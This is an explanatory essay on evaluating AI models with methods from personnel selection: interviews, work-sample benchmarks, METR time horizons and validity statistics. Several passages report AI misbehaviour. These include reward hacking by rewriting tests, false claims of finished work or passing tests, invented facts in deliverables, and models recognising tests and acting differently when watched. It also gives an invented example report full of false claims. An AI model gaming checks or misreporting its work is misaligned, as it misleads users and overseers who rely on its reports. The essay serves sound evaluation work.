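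Feedback then raised the scores by 17 to 30 percentage points. Some of this increase comes from the design. The interviewer challenges only the answers it judges wrong, so a candidate gets extra chances to correct its errors but is rarely pushed to change a right answer. The feedback also contains information, much as the students' follow-ups did. The later scores therefore measure how well a model responds to correction from someone who can spot its mistakes, which many users cannot do. An interviewer would also have to challenge correct answers to test whether a model keeps them under pressure.

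Kim and colleagues tested the protection against memorisation by training several versions of two small models, some on the test questions. The table shows the average results for each group of versions.

| Model and training | Original questions | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, trained on the test questions | 73% | 11% |
| OLMoE, not trained on them | 8% | 5% |
| Zephyr, trained on the test questions | 47% | 11% |
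| Zephyr, not trained on them | 8% | 2% |

Rewriting the test questions removed most of the advantage from training on them. The advantage fell from 65 percentage points to about 6 for OLMoE, and from about 39 to 9 for Zephyr. The versions trained on the test questions still scored at least twice as high as the others, although the researchers call the remaining scores comparable. Training on similar problems could have taught these versions some real mathematics, or the rewritten questions could have been close enough to the originals for memorization to help.

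The evidence that interviewing reduces the bias towards long answers is less convincing. On a set of science and technology questions, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.37 with an ordinary model judge, and it weakened as the interview went on. But after two rounds of feedback, five of the six models scored above 95%, which left little variation in scores for length to influence.

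Interviewing also did not always make results more consistent. When the researchers repeated the interviews five times, the standard deviation of the science scores fell from 2.4 percentage points at the first answer to 0.8 at the fifth. The standard deviation rose from 3.6 to 7.0 points for mathematics and from 5.3 to 13.3 for the harder problems. Kim and colleagues explain that candidates started with low scores on these problems and occasionally reached the right answer with the help of feedback. Anyone interviewing a model about difficult work should therefore repeat the interview several times before relying on the score.

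The follow-up questions did expose some correct answers that a model could not back up. On another set of reasoning problems, when the original answer had been right, GPT-4o answered 96% of the follow-ups correctly and DeepSeek-Math answered 42%. Poor conversational skills may account for some of DeepSeek-Math's failures, since it replied with code for solving an equation when asked elsewhere for article headlines.

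However, the follow-ups depend on each model's earlier answers, so different models face different questions. The researchers intend them mainly for understanding a model's behaviour, not for comparing accuracy between models. An evaluator who wants to rank models could score only fixed follow-ups and use the improvised ones for diagnosis. The interviewer also makes mistakes. GPT-4o was accurate about 90% of the time in this role, and a weaker interviewer could reward a bluff or correct an answer that was already right.

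### Why past-behaviour questions suit models badly

When a job candidate describes settling a dispute at work, former colleagues may remember the event. A language model has no comparable work history. If asked about "a time when you handled an angry customer", it may say so, or it may produce a convincing story that nobody can check. Scoring the story higher would penalise honesty and encourage bluffing.

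An evaluator could supply logs of the model's earlier work and ask about them. The model's claims about the logs would be easy to verify, but the interview would mainly test how well the model reads and summarises them. Examining the logs directly would usually be better, since in Blandfort and Pawar's study another model made better use of such records than the model itself did. Logs can also be misleading if the developer selected them, or if the model has since received new training, instructions or tools.

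Hypothetical questions are easier to adapt for models, but they test whether a model knows what someone should do, not what the model itself would do. Psychologists originally justified these questions by assuming that people's intentions predict their actions, which is doubtful for models because they often mispredict their own behaviour. Unlike most employers, an evaluator can often put the model in the situation immediately and see what it does.

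### From explaining a skill to using it

In their research on "Potemkin understanding," Mancoridis and colleagues found that models often failed to apply concepts they had defined correctly. An interviewer who asked only for definitions would have missed those failures.

A short structured interview can test both the explanation and the use of a concept. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can judge if a safety measure worked. The relevant concept is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The interview has four questions:

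- **Opening question:** A city installed speed cameras at the 20 junctions with the most accidents last year. Accidents there have since fallen from 200 to 140 a year. How would you judge whether the cameras worked?
- **Checkable detail:** Which figure would you ask for first, and what value would make you doubt the cameras?
- **Changed premise:** Suppose the city had drawn the 20 junctions by lot from all its junctions. How would your answer change?
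- **Application:** Another city drew lots among its 40 worst junctions. The 20 that got cameras went from 200 accidents to 140, and the other 20 went from 200 to 150. How many accidents did the cameras prevent?

The evaluator writes the rating scale before seeing any answers.

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening question | Ignores how the city chose the junctions | Explains that junctions picked after a bad year would probably improve anyway | Also suggests a fair comparison, such as equally bad junctions without cameras |
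| Checkable detail | Names no useful figure | Names a useful figure | Also gives a value that would count against the cameras |
| Changed premise | Does not explain what changes | Explains that there is no longer a bad year to recover from | Also points out that the other junctions are now a fair comparison |
| Application | Credits the cameras with all 60 fewer accidents, or gives no estimate | Estimates about 10 | Also warns that the difference could be chance |

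The warning about chance matters because random variation alone could easily produce a difference of 17 accidents between two groups with counts this large. The next table scores two invented candidates, one polished and one plain.

| Question | Polished answer | Score | Plain answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening question | "A robust evaluation would weigh traffic, weather and driver behaviour. The 30% reduction is highly encouraging." | 0 | "It's not all the cameras. You picked the worst ones, so they'd drop anyway. Check bad ones with no camera." | 2 |
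| Checkable detail | "Five years of accident records for these junctions, broken down by severity." | 1 | "This year's count at bad junctions with no camera. If they also went from 200 to 140, the cameras did nothing." | 2 |
| Changed premise | "Random selection would strengthen the study, but the same rigorous framework applies." | 0 | "Then you didn't pick them for a bad year, so there's no reason they'd drop." | 1 |
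| Application | "The cameras prevented 60 accidents, clearly outperforming the other junctions." | 0 | "150 minus 140, so about 10." | 1 |
| Total | | 1 | | 6 |

A judge who went by overall impression might prefer the first candidate, but it earns one point on the scale, for records that would show whether last year was unusually bad. The plain candidate loses two points for real omissions, not for its style.

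A follow-up such as "Could the choice of junctions explain the fall?" would give the polished candidate the answer it had missed, and "Please elaborate" would invite another polished answer. The question about a figure and a value asks for something the evaluator can check, without revealing why the original fall might be misleading.

A third candidate might explain regression to the mean perfectly and name the right comparison, then repeat the same explanation for the lottery and credit the cameras with preventing 60 accidents. It would score 2, 2, 0 and 0, for a total of 4. A candidate who scored 1 on every question would have the same total, but would have produced a usable estimate, which the third candidate did not. The evaluator should therefore report the application score separately.

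One application question is not enough to judge a model, because it might guess correctly or recognise a familiar example. The evaluator could write several versions with different numbers and settings, such as schools that receive extra teachers after poor exam results. In half of the runs, the model should get the application question first, in a new conversation. If it succeeds only after explaining the concept, the earlier questions may have revealed which concept to use. A user who only asks for an estimate would not provide that help.

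## Work-sample tests and how they can be faked

The last question in the speed-camera interview called for a number rather than an explanation. A work-sample test consists entirely of tasks like that, done in conditions close to those of the job.

### Signs and samples

In *Signs, Samples, and Criteria*, Wernimont and Campbell (1968) complained that employers mostly used tests as *signs*, or evidence of an underlying attribute that was supposed to produce good work. They wanted employers to collect *samples* of the behaviour the job requires. A bookkeeper's score on a reasoning test is a sign, while an hour spent reconciling a ledger with a bank statement is a sample. An employer using a sample only has to assume that people will later do the task about as well as they did in the test, without having to identify the right attribute, measure it and show that it affects the work. Wernimont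 and Campbell also expected samples to make faking less of a problem.

The same test can be a sign for one job and a sample for another. A friendly, accurate conversation is a sample of a customer-service chatbot's work, but only a sign of how well a model will update a company's accounts.

An employer builds a work sample from a job analysis, which lists the tasks, how often they come up and how much depends on them. Experienced workers help choose a few tasks that are important, typical and short enough to test. The employer then reproduces the materials, such as a ledger and a bank statement, and writes the scoring key before anyone takes the test. The key can cover the product (whether the corrected ledger balances), the process (whether the candidate checked the original invoice) or both. Two raters score some of the same work to see whether they agree.

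*A Meta-Analysis of Work Sample Test Validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005) is the source of the 0.33 coefficient that Sackett and colleagues use for these tests. It also reports that people who do well on cognitive ability tests tend to do well on work samples, so work samples partly measure general ability.

The average validity of work samples is no higher than that of structured interviews, so the case for using them on language models depends on other advantages. A model that can describe how to reconcile a ledger but can't do it will fail the test. Trials are also easier to repeat with a model. An applicant will tolerate one or two and learns from the first, whereas an evaluator can start a model afresh on the same task 20 times, with identical materials, and see how much the results vary. Employers can't give a work sample to people they still have to train, but this limitation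 matters less for models because an evaluator usually wants to know what a model can do now.

### Building tests from real jobs

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built OpenAI's *GDPval*, the best-known work sample for AI models, much as a personnel psychologist would. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, chose the occupations with the largest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. That gave 44 occupations, from lawyers to film editors. For the job analysis, they used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation and rates their importance and frequency.

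Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, the professional's own finished product. Other experts reviewed each task about five times. A typical task takes an expert around seven hours.

For 220 of the tasks, an expert in the same occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables from people and models. The comparison was not perfectly blind, since models have recognisable styles and Grok sometimes named itself. Two experts agreed on the better deliverable 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, although the researchers do not consider it a full substitute for them.

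In the 2025 scores, which are now out of date, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated at least as good as the professional's. It was especially strong on layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. The ratings are also noisy. When the researchers showed other experts the tasks GPT-5 had lost, 23% of the new ratings favoured GPT-5. About 29% called its work bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest called it acceptable but weaker than the human version.

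### Newer results on real work

Artificial Analysis now runs its own version, GDPval-AA v2.1, in which models can browse the web and run commands. It converts the results of blind comparisons into Elo ratings, a scale from chess. These ratings measure which model's work graders preferred, so a model can rate highly even if its work wasn't fit to use.

Other tests set a fixed standard, and the best models of 2026 still fail these most of the time. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, worth $144,000 in total according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent (a model that uses tools and works through many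 steps on its own) at the benchmark's release did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects, and that Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models everyday tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

The legal software company Harvey has built a test around client cases, in which an AI agent must find what it needs among contracts, emails and templates, then write a document that a lawyer could review. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one task, a fictional $458 million takeover of a software company. The agent has to find every clause in eight contracts that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risks and draft a memo for the board. The scoring key lists 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted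 in the documents, and the agent gets credit only if it meets all 57.

Under this rule, a low failure rate on individual criteria can become a high failure rate on whole tasks. An agent that meets 94.4% of criteria misses about three out of 57. If its failures were independent, it would meet all 57 criteria on only about 4% of tasks that long. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that when the company first ran its version of the test, in July 2026, four of the 28 models met more than 90% of the criteria, but 13 did not complete any tasks.

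The current version also checks each document for invented facts. The table shows selected results from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* as of early December 2026. The score is the share of tasks that earn full credit, averaged over three model judges.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% | $7.33 |
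| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% | $6.35 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% | $3.43 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Medium) | 90.5% | 0.03 | 8.1% | $2.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% | $39.84 |

Among the top 15 entries, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria but also produced the most fabrications. If these were scattered at random across its documents, only about 19% of the documents would contain none. GPT-6.2 Astra on its medium setting has nearly the same score because it fabricates very little but leaves more out.

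### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses work samples to estimate a *time horizon*. It pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that its human testers know little about a project when they start, so a two-hour task would take a newcomer two hours but a colleague who knew the project less time.

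In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's estimates with a set of longer tasks. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

The doubling rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also holds for the new tasks, a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The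 uncertainty may well be larger for these tasks, because most of their human times are estimates, as Faisal notes.

The difficulty of tasks for AI models does not rise evenly with the time they take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

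METR also added tasks that a program can't score, such as designing an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research and scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On evaluation design, however, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. METR has only a few of these tasks, so it can't yet say how fast models are improving at them.

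Tasks with checkable answers are easy to score, so evaluators prefer them and developers can train models on them. A work sample made up only of such tasks may therefore overstate how well a model will perform if it will mostly do work without checkable answers.

### Whether answers predict work

If scores on question-and-answer tests closely predicted results on work samples, evaluators could skip the work samples. No one seems to have published a correlation between the two for GDPval or Harvey's benchmark. Artificial Analysis plots its legal scores against its general Intelligence Index, but that index includes knowledge work and coding, so the chart can't show how well question-and-answer tests alone predict the legal scores.

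A model's rank can change a great deal from one test to another. Claude Fable 5.2 led AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge, on both accuracy and net score, but is thirteenth on the legal list. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch's index of general capability, but neither met Epoch's standard for employees.

These cases involve only leading models, whose general scores are close together. This range restriction would weaken any correlation among them, just as it does among people an employer has already hired. Across models of all sizes, the correlation would probably be high, because newer and bigger models tend to be better at nearly everything. But a buyer choosing between two leading models needs to know what predicts the difference between them.

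### How bluffing gets back in

A work-sample test avoids rewarding talk only if the evaluator scores the work itself. An agent usually submits a file with a message describing what it did, and a busy reader may rely on the message. In the GDPval trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 frequently failed to provide promised deliverables. Experts comparing the files would notice this, but a judge who read only the closing message might not.

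A real file can also contain invented facts. All the models in the GDPval trials sometimes made up data or miscalculated, and the problem persists in Muse Spark's legal documents. Professional formatting makes such errors harder to suspect. The Harvey criteria alone did not catch them, because a criterion such as "identifies the consent clause in the supply contract" does not test the document's other claims.

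An agent may also satisfy the scoring program without doing the task as intended, which AI researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, an agent told to make a failing program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. METR used another AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning and found many cases of cheating, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to hack, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

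Even honest success on an automatic test can overstate the quality of the work. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The study found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent agents' repairs that passed the benchmark's tests. METR has also found that agents' results drop substantially when it scores the whole piece of work and not just the part a program can check.

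A model trained on thousands of reports that end in "all tests pass" may write that sentence whether or not it ran the tests, so the evaluator has to check the claim.

### Checking the work

Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to find out why a company's accounts don't match its bank statement, correct the error and write a short report. The table gives four invented claims from such a report, each with a check that exposes it.

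| Claim in the report | Check | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| "I compared all 312 transactions with the bank statement." | Read the log of the agent's actions | It opened one of the statement's three pages |
| "I corrected invoice 2047 from £1,580 to £1,850." | Open the ledger | The invoice still shows £1,580 |
| "The accounts now match the bank balance." | Run the reconciliation again | They differ by £270 |
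| "The supplier confirmed the amount by email." | Search the files supplied | There is no such email |

No single check would be enough. If the agent had instead added an unexplained £270 entry, the reconciliation would succeed, and only someone who opened the ledger would see why. If it had corrected the right invoice by luck, the ledger and the reconciliation would look fine, and only the log would show that it had skipped two pages.

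The log must come from the software that runs the agent's tools, because a list of steps written by the agent is just another part of the report. Even a genuine log can show only that the agent opened a page, not that it used what was there.

Some benchmarks are scored without using the agent's account of what it did. EnterpriseOps-Gym, which tests office tasks such as updating customer records, scores the state of the databases when the agent has finished. METR uses software and staff to look for reward hacking in each batch of runs, and several people review the suspicious runs before METR settles the scores.

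Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 checks every document for invented facts by comparing it with the task's source files. A single *material* hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, reduces the task's score to zero. Minor errors don't affect the score. The rule makes sense even for an otherwise excellent document, because a lawyer who knows that one fact in it is invented has to recheck all of them. Harvey's own studies found that hallucinations strongly influenced which documents lawyers preferred.

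The hallucination check also discourages an agent from asserting as much as possible to meet the criteria, and the criteria discourage it from submitting a nearly empty page to avoid hallucinations.

An evaluator should also score how accurately an agent reports its own results. Suppose agent A completes 70 of 100 tasks and claims success on all 100. Agent B completes 60, claims success on those, and admits failure on 35 of the other 40. A has finished more work, but 30 of its 100 claims of success are false, and its user has to check everything to find them. B claims success on 65 tasks, and 5 of those claims are false. The share of failed tasks that an agent reports as finished is 100% for A and 12.5% for B. This share is the counterpart of the hallucination rate on factual questions, and it may matter more than the ten extra tasks to someone who can't check every result.

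### Maximum and typical performance

A fair test with real results can still show a candidate on an unusually good day. In *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance*, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) compared supermarket cashiers' speed and accuracy in a short test with the checkout system's records of their ordinary shifts. The two were only weakly related, so the quickest cashiers in the test were often not the quickest in a normal week.

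The test measured *maximum* performance, which is how well people do when they know they are being watched, have been told to do their best and only have to keep it up briefly. Nearly everyone tries hard under those conditions, so differences in performance come mostly from ability. The shift records measured *typical* performance, which also depends on how hard people try when nobody is watching. Most work-sample tests meet all three conditions for measuring maximum performance.

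A language model's results, like a person's, depend on the conditions, and evaluators usually arrange good ones. METR tries out different tools and settings on a small set of tasks before the main test. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a long prompt telling GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting. The share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. When they cut the instructions to 42% of their usual length, leaving the model to work out where the data was and what format to use, its work got worse. Most people's requests at work probably resemble the shorter version.

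Repeated trials also separate what a model can do from what it does reliably. A model that succeeds in 70% of independent attempts at a task will succeed at least once in six attempts 99.9% of the time, but will succeed in all six only 12% of the time. An average success rate alone hides this difference. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks it always succeeded on could rely on it for those.

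Being watched may affect models too. METR's notes describe a study from November 2026 covering 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the setting looked fake. A fake setting, such as a fictional company with suspiciously tidy files, could also help a model tell a test from real work, though that is a different task. A model that recognised a test might check its work more carefully than it would for a customer.

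Figures from inside AI companies suggest that models perform much worse on ordinary work than on tests. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on the more checkable tasks in METR's original set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal, the companies' figures are about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google.

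Only part of that gap can come from the difference between maximum and typical performance. The companies' tasks are different and messier, some may have been impossible, and Naam's horizons for the latest models are estimates based on a general index. The cashiers, by contrast, did the same job in both settings. A comparable study of a model would run a random sample of real requests twice, once as users wrote them and once with an evaluator's careful prompt and generous limits, and check both sets of results the same way.

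### What work samples cost

Each work sample covers only a small part of a job, and results on one part may not carry over to another. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. An evaluator who generalized from either result would have badly misjudged the other. GDPval leaves out manual work, tasks that need confidential data or specialist software, and any dealings with other people, which take up much of the day in many of its 44 occupations.

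Expert grading usually costs far more than running the model. Ten attempts at one of Harvey's tasks cost about $64 with GPT-6.2 Astra on its highest setting. For each model, GDPval collected nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks. Each comparison took over an hour, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours of professional time.

Checking also limits what a model is worth to its users. The GDPval researchers estimate the time a task takes if an expert tries the model once and redoes the work when the result isn't good enough:

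expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the model's working time, R is the time needed to review the result, w is the chance that the result is good enough, and H is the time the expert would take alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109, while M was a few minutes at most. Trying the model therefore saves time only if w is above about 109/404, or 27%. GPT-5, with a win rate of 39%, would have made experts about 12% faster. GPT-4o, with 12.5%, would have slowed them down. The formula assumes that the expert spots every bad result, so it doesn't account for the harm from a bluff the expert misses.

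Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

The tasks then go out of date. Once models succeed at nearly every task in a set, the result depends on the few remaining failures and becomes sensitive to small choices in the analysis. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models. The correction lowered some of these horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). By May, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

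Published tasks can also leak into training data, as published foils can. Harvey has released its benchmark openly, but Artificial Analysis runs its version on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. This helps protect the test from leaks, but outsiders have to trust that the private tasks resemble real legal work and that the scoring keys are right. An organisation that builds a sample from its own recent work avoids both problems, since the tasks are new to the model and its staff can judge whether they are realistic.

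## Building one assessment and checking what it predicts

Even a work sample taken from an organisation's own files covers only a few of its tasks, so employers usually combine it with other measures. They start from a job analysis and choose measures that are likely to err in different ways. They decide in advance how to combine the results, and later check whether each measure improved their predictions. Combining measures is especially useful to an evaluator who plans to pick the highest scorer, because high scores are more likely than others to reflect bluffing.

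### Why the top scorers bluff more than average

Suppose a test score is the sum of three independent parts:

score = ability + bluffing + noise

Ability has a variance of 1, and bluffing and noise each have a variance of 0.5. The variance of the score is then 2, and its correlation with ability is 1/√2, or 0.71. If the evaluator could remove the bluffing, the variance would fall to 1.5 and the correlation would rise to 1/√1.5, or 0.82.

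If all three parts follow normal distributions, the top 5% of candidates score 2.06 standard deviations above the mean on average. Multiplying 2.06 by each part's correlation with the score (0.71 for ability and 0.5 for bluffing) puts these candidates about 1.46 standard deviations above the mean in ability and 1.03 in bluffing. An evaluator who picks from the top therefore gets able candidates who also bluff much more than most. With only five candidates, the highest scorer averages 0.82 standard deviations above the mean in ability and 0.58 in bluffing.

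Repeating the test doesn't solve this. Averaging many runs removes the noise, which raises the mean ability of the top 5% to 1.68. But it also raises their mean bluffing to 1.19, because bluffing now accounts for more of the difference between candidates' scores.

Adding a measure with a different weakness works better. Suppose its score reflects the same ability, but its noise and inflation are independent of the first score's, with the same variances as before. The average of the two scores then correlates at 0.82 with ability, compared with 0.76 if the same bluffing inflates both.

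The variances are invented, and bluffing may not be independent of ability. In Levashina and colleagues' study, government applicants who claimed more foils knew less. If ability and bluffing correlated at −0.3, the original score's correlation with ability would fall from 0.71 to 0.63.

### What a second measure adds

A measure has *incremental validity* if it improves the prediction of performance beyond what the other measures already achieve. Suppose two measures have validity coefficients r₁ and r₂ and a correlation of r₁₂ with each other. The best weighted combination has a validity of R, where

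R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂)/(1 − r₁₂²)

Structured interviews have a coefficient of 0.42 and work samples 0.33. If their scores correlated at 0.3, the combination would reach 0.47. If they correlated at 0.7, it would reach only 0.42, and the work sample would add almost nothing to the interview.

Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of every combination of up to five common measures, including structured interviews, ability tests and integrity tests. The average was 0.47 with their revised coefficients and 0.51 with the older ones, so the revision lowered the estimated validity of combined measures much less than that of some single measures.

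The measures at the top of their list are mostly specific to a job. Hough and Oswald, in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, argue that a major reason these measures rank high is that what they test matches what the employer wants to predict. They cite a study in which tests of judgement in dealing with people predicted performance at medical schools that emphasised patient care, but not at those that emphasised basic science. But they also cite a meta-analysis in which matching narrow mental abilities to job tasks made little difference.

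Hough and Oswald also warn that likability can raise both interview ratings and later performance ratings, which makes the interview look more valid than it is. Using the same model judge to score a test and the later work could cause the same error, because a style the judge favours would raise both scores.

The evaluator must also choose between weights and hurdles. A weighted average lets a strong result make up for a weak one, which is reasonable for background knowledge and clear writing but not for invented sources. A hurdle is a minimum that a candidate must meet regardless of its other results. But each hurdle rejects some good candidates by chance. A candidate with a 90% chance of passing each of four independent hurdles has only a 66% chance of passing all four. Fixing the weights and hurdles before seeing any results prevents the evaluator from adjusting them to favour a particular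 candidate.

### Whether two tests agree for the right reason

Two tests can agree because they measure the same ability or because they share a method, such as a judge who likes polished answers. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to distinguish these explanations. Researchers measure several traits, each with several methods, and put all the correlations in one table. They then make four checks:

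- Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree clearly better than chance.
- They should agree more than measures that share neither a trait nor a method.
- They should also agree more than measures of different traits that share a method.
- The traits should show the same pattern of relationships whichever methods the researchers use.

Many tests fail to isolate the trait they are meant to measure. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske discuss, pupils' ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of the same classmates' honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have reflected a general impression of each child more than any particular trait.

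Campbell and Fiske also discuss a 1936 study of a social intelligence test, comparing three of its parts with three parts of a test of "mental alertness", or general intelligence. Each test had one part based on memory, one on comprehension and one on vocabulary. The table shows averages of the correlations they report.

| Parts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Both social intelligence, different kinds of task | 0.28 |
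| Social intelligence and mental alertness, different kinds of task | 0.33 |
| Social intelligence and mental alertness, same kind of task | 0.42 |
| Both mental alertness, different kinds of task | 0.48 |

Scores on the parts of the social intelligence test correlated less with each other than with scores on parts of the other test. The results therefore gave no reason to think the social intelligence test measured a separate ability.

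In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted these checks to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other, so a high "reasoning" score may not show anything distinct from a high "knowledge" score. General ability could account for much of this overlap, and the researchers did not remove its effect.

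Benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests) mostly grouped together if a model judge scored them. Whether two benchmarks both used a model judge was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked the models than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. This could happen if model judges all give polished answers higher scores, but the study did not test that explanation.

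Some benchmarks also seem to measure something other than what they were built to measure. In one question from BBQ, a popular test of social bias, a man and a woman both go to the gym, and the model must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that it can't be determined from the text. A model might choose the man because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

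### Whether benchmarks predict anything else

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from conference papers published up to 2024. About 53% of the papers gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) adds that researchers rarely check benchmarks against the results of actual use, and warns against treating good short-term performance as evidence of a lasting benefit.

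Some researchers have tested whether one set of benchmarks predicts another. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, four of them based on professional or multi-step work, including GDPval. Among the 96 model configurations with complete results, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The four work benchmarks correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with each other. So across a wide range of models, scores on academic questions tend to rise with results on work samples.

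Much of this agreement may just reflect progress over time. A single general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) similarly found that the "capabilities" researchers extract from benchmark scores are often just proxies for model size. Kearns proposes a statistical model that separates size, capability and measurement error. It predicted scores on new benchmarks better than a method based on size and benchmark scores alone.

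A buyer usually compares models from about the same period, so the general trend is of little help. Zhu tested how much the benchmarks reveal beyond a single overall score. The average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the differences between models on a work benchmark. A prediction based on three factors explained 81%, but this advantage disappeared with a different type of statistical model. The evidence that the benchmarks reveal more than an overall score is therefore modest.

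*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) found weaker predictions for particular skills. It tested 23 open models on four common-sense benchmarks and on eight tasks that should require common sense, such as working out what someone falsely believes. The benchmarks consistently improved predictions for unfamiliar model families on only two of the eight tasks, with smaller or less consistent gains on some others. Models moved an average of six places between the benchmark and task rankings. No correlation remained statistically significant once the study controlled for model size, family and general ability, although 23 models are too few to rule out a real relationship.

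They also tested revised versions of the four benchmarks, in which researchers had removed or reworded questions to fix known problems. Such fixes are still worthwhile, but the revised versions did not predict the tasks any better. In one case, the original benchmark correlated at 0.88 with the false-belief task, while a reworded version that Gevers and Daelemans had helped write correlated at only 0.35.

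Both studies used scores on one test to predict scores on another, so neither shows how well a score predicts the quality of a model's work for its users.

### Mollick's job interview for AI

Ethan Mollick proposed a more direct approach in *Giving your AI a Job Interview* (2025), published in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He argues that a company choosing a model to advise hundreds of employees should take as much care as it would in hiring a senior manager. He recommends that the company write realistic tasks based on its own needs, run each task several times, have experts judge the results and compare models directly. The company should repeat this several times a year as new models appear.

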